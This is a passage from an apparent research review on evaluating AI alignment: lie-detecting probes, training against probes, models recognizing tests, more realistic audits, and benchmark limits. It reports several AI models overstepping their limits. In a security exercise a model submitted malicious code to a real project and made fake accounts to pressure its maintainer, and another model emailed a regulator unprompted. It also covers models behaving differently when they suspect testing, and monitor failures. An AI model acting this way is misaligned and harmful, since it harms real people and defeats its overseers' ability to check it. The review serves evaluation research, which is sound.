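If 100 of a million replies are lies, a probe that catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies raises 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If ordinary traffic differs from the reference set and the false-alarm rate there is really 5%, about one alarm in 560 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, a developer would need to run the probe on around 33,000 honest replies from the relevant traffic and get no false alarms.

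Setting the threshold requires no lies, so developers can use the monitored model's own replies even if they had to script the lies. Ordinary traffic is easy to collect and almost entirely honest. FIBS set its thresholds on the same harmless steps that it used for testing, so its detection rates at 1% false alarms assume a reference set that exactly matches real use. The paper acknowledges that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

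Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighting each kind of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. The weights make the tradeoff explicit, but someone still has to choose them and the validation data.

### When the model keeps training

Further training can change a model's activations even if nobody trains it against the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to recognize whether a problem's answer could be derived, then applied it unchanged after reinforcement learning. In ten runs where the model's behavior collapsed, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. But the average score for problems with no derivable answer had risen to between 2 and 13, above the cutoff of zero, so the probe now classified a typical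 one as solvable. Recalibrating the cutoff might have been enough to correct this error.

Response length can also change during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes became unreliable as responses grew longer, and adopts one of the Gemini designs instead.

Using the probe's score as a training signal is riskier, because optimization favors any change that lowers the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared a fixed probe with one refitted throughout training. Training against the fixed probe moved the model's activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary but left much of the harmful behavior in place. Regular refitting substantially reduced harmful behavior and improved honesty, with little loss of general ability.

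For each refit, the researchers ran the current version of the model over the same labeled texts to get new activations. In this experiment, the probe needed up-to-date activations from the monitored model but no new labeled examples of its behavior.

After training, a newly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before. This is encouraging for later monitoring, but the experiments covered only two kinds of behavior in models with at most 14 billion parameters. A probe that can detect a property in labeled texts also may not catch whatever misbehavior the trained model still produces.

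A developer can use a probe less directly, to choose which replies to check carefully. In the 2026 study of preference learning, Hollinsworth and colleagues sent replies that the probe flagged to a reliable labeler and the rest to a cheap one that tended to prefer undetected lies. They then trained a reward model on the labels and a policy on the reward model. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the final replies from a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% of those from a 405-billion-parameter model. Refitting the probe on the trained policy's activations did not meaningfully change these rates, but training had changed the policies only slightly, with a KL divergence of about 0.15.

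## Does a test set still represent use when the model can recognize it?

Even with the right mix of prompts, an evaluator has to assume that the model treats a test prompt as it would treat the same prompt from a user. This is usually a safe assumption for an image classifier, but a language model may detect clues that it is being tested, such as a company that doesn't exist or a tool whose results look too neat. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported on an open-source agent it had run in a sealed-off computing environment. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite measures meant to prevent this.

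### How recognition biases a test

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of cases. It misbehaves at rate r₁ in those cases and at rate r₀ in the rest, so its overall rate is s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀. If the prompts are otherwise the same in testing and in use, then

rate in use − rate in test = (s in test − s in use) × (r₀ − r₁).

Matching the test set's topics and their frequencies to those in real use doesn't change how often the model suspects a test or how much that suspicion affects its behavior. The gap between its behavior in testing and in use closes only if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings or behaves the same whether or not it suspects one.

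Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does, and that it suspects a test in 1% of real requests. Its successor is identical except that it recognizes tests much more often.

| | Test cases recognized | Misbehavior in the test | Misbehavior in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 20% | 1.62% | 1.98% |
| Later model | 95% | 0.20% | 1.98% |

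The later model looks eight times better, but users would notice no difference. Reweighting can correct this only if the evaluator knows which cases the model recognized, and even then few useful cases remain. The later model fails to recognize only 50 of the 1,000 test cases. If it behaves well in all 1,000, the rule of three seems to put its misbehavior rate below 0.3%, but the limit for unrecognized cases is 6%. If it recognizes every case, reweighting can't help because the sample contains no unrecognized cases.

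Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than in use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act more recklessly than it would in use, because it sees no real victims, while one that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may act more carefully.

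### Making tests harder to recognize

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to reduce the share of tests that models recognize. They worked with Petri, in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and writes both the user's messages and the tools' results. Their main method, critique refinement, adds three steps to each of the auditor's turns:

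1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the tested model points out what makes each draft look like a test, and the auditor revises it. They do this twice.
3. The copy compares the drafts in pairs, and the auditor continues with the one that looks most like real use.

The team measured recognition in two ways. First, a judge model scored how openly the tested model voiced suspicion, which probably understates recognition because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Second, a copy of the tested model saw one full audit and one real conversation from WildChat and picked the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit 50% of the time.

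Critique refinement raised the audits' win rate from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% with Claude Opus 4.8, from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5, and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the models could still identify most audits when asked. These results probably overstate how often the models would notice a test unprompted, partly because Petri's scenarios differ from ordinary chats in subject as well as realism.

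Misbehavior scores rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. The team also tried a variant with 11 rounds of criticism, in which the auditor continued with the draft that the tested model rated most likely to be real use. The table shows the results before and after.

| Tested model | Audit's win rate | Voiced suspicion | Misbehavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 83% | 24% → 2% | 23% → 36% |
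| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 35% | 13% → 2% | 10% → 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% → 11% | 19% → under 1% | 14% → 16% |

For two of the three models, the drop in voiced suspicion explains only part of the increase in misbehavior in the last column. If we treat the scores as shares of cases and assume that Haiku never misbehaved when it voiced suspicion, the share of cases in which it could misbehave rose from 76% to 98%. That would raise its score from 23% to about 30%, but the actual score was 36%. The same calculation gives about 11% for Sonnet, whose actual score was 18%, and about 17% for Opus 4.7, which is enough to explain all of its small rise. The rest of the increase for Haiku and Sonnet probably comes from suspicion that the models didn't voice or from changes in the scenarios.

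Ahlqvist and colleagues found that refining the audits changed the scenarios, making them longer, more gradual and less blunt. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was stated openly, but often went along when it was part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehavior in the original audits consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to turn to. The refined audits never produced that combination, so GPT-5.5's score fell. Greater realism therefore changed the mix of cases as well as the model's suspicion, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

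More realistic tests don't always reveal more misbehavior. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero.

They also ran models inside the software that real coding agents use, such as Claude Code. On coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5, and it didn't reduce voiced suspicion. To check whether the tasks were revealing that the audits were tests, the team used a method from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), opening each audit with the first message of a real coding session and comparing the result with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20%. So even with a real task, something in the simulated environment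 still made most audits recognizable as tests. Replaying real chats avoids much of this problem, as OpenAI's deployment simulations showed, but it produces few of the rare, high-stakes situations that Petri can create.

### Replays of a real incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

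If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, then better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this at UK AISI. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers edited the summary from just before the malicious submission. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

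With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run, counting runs where it only prepared. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts about the target, although 3 of 25 is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

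These results suggest that the model's statements about a simulation were partly an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of them favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers who use such assistants normally have these files too. They conclude that evaluators should treat misbehavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

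The replays were simulations, so the edited summaries may not have fully convinced the model. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that acts recklessly in an apparent simulation can therefore cause real harm.

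The same UK AISI team ran eight models through 100 invented security exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The apparent improvement at Anthropic could be real, or it could resemble the one in the two-model example. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains it.

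GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the test may overstate how often it would attack a real network.

### Recognizing a bad action and avoiding it

Mythos 5 could identify the attack as harmful and still carry it out. An evaluator who had only asked it questions would have concluded that it understood the limits of the exercise. Many alignment benchmarks have a similar weakness because they use prewritten answers and never let the model write its own.

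Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, states the difference formally. Draw prompts from the same distribution in both cases, and let the loss measure how bad an answer is, from 0 to a maximum L. Then

risk in use = average loss when the model writes the answers,

risk on the benchmark = average loss over the benchmark's fixed answers.

Razeghi proves that the two risks differ by at most 2 × L × TV, where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The factor of 2 is needed only if the loss can be negative as well as positive. For a loss between 0 and L, the bound is L × TV.

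In the four-type example, suppose the benchmark's answers come from the base policy and the model under test is the mildly optimized policy. If the loss is 1 for type D and 0 for everything else, the risk is 1% on the benchmark and 17% in use. The total variation distance is 0.56, so the tighter limit allows a gap of up to 56 percentage points. The looser limit allows 112, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100.

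Benchmark risk, as Razeghi defines it, is the same for every model, because neither the prompts nor the answers depend on the model. Real benchmarks avoid this by asking the model to choose between the fixed answers or by comparing the probabilities it gives them, which measures whether the model can tell a good answer from a bad one. This is useful for a reward model, which judges answers. For a model that writes answers or takes actions, it is at best indirect evidence, and the replays show how misleading it can be.

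### What eight questions leave out

Letting a model write its own answers doesn't help much if the evaluator asks too few questions, as in much of the research on emergent misalignment. In this phenomenon, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes it to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies still measure it with small question sets, some with fewer than ten questions, and report a single rate.

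Sampling more answers to the same questions doesn't solve this problem. If misbehavior rates vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, eight randomly chosen questions leave a standard error of about 0.07 in the average rate, even with unlimited answers to each. With 400 questions, it would be 0.01.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 items, with about 400 for each of eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured how each behavior changed. They left out test items on the training data's subject to avoid counting what the training had directly taught. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with harmless answers. These models showed almost no increase in misbehavior,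 so the test prompts alone can't explain the effect.

Models with nearly the same score on a standard set of eight questions could differ substantially in which behaviors had changed. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. If two such models had the same overall rate, a single score wouldn't distinguish them.

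With hundreds of items per behavior, sampling error is probably too small to explain substantial differences. Some of them may come from chance variation between training runs, because the team trained each model only once on each dataset. The larger benchmark also covers the listed behaviors evenly, so it shows which of them changed but not how often any would occur in use.

### The same model in two products

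Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that even a perfect test of a model would not establish how a product built on it behaves. They write

B = f(M, S, C),

where B is the deployed behavior, M is the model, S is the surrounding software, including the prompt, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and the oversight they work under.

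Their example is two medical assistants that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, which answers at once. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first, and withhold a recommendation until it has those details. A test of the model alone gives one result for both products, so it can't show that one is safer.

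Evidence from Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that evaluators can't measure the effect of the surrounding software once and apply the same adjustment to every model. They tested three leading models in four setups and had people rate 180 transcripts without knowing which setup had produced them. A prompt telling the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top score for doing so and had no measurable effect on another. None of the 16 benchmarks they reviewed measured this kind of help.

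The argument is sound, but a company that sells one product can still test the model with that product's own prompt and tools, which fixes S, and on a sample of its users' requests, which covers part of C. A company that sells access to its model can't do this for every product that customers will build. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of the model alone are still useful evidence about the model.

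### What stress tests are for

Many of these objections assume that a test should represent use, but stress tests are meant to find failures. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. Good opportunities for serious misbehavior may be rare in ordinary traffic, so testers create them. Few users will give Mythos 5 an impossible security exercise, so its 60% attack rate does not predict how often it will attack in ordinary use. But the three runs in which it attacked despite an explicit prohibition disprove any claim that it always obeys one.

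This defense works only for tests that find a problem. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Testers may therefore want one method for finding failures and another for supporting a claim of safety. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared critique refinement with a cheaper kind of audit that spent 235 turns on several branches of a scenario instead of 30 turns on one, at roughly similar total cost. The worst branch showed more misbehavior than the refined audits, but even the most realistic branch had a win rate of only 18% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement. The researchers recommend the extra branches for provoking the most misbehavior from current models, which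 rarely appear to game evaluations, and the more realistic audits for anyone worried that a model might do so.
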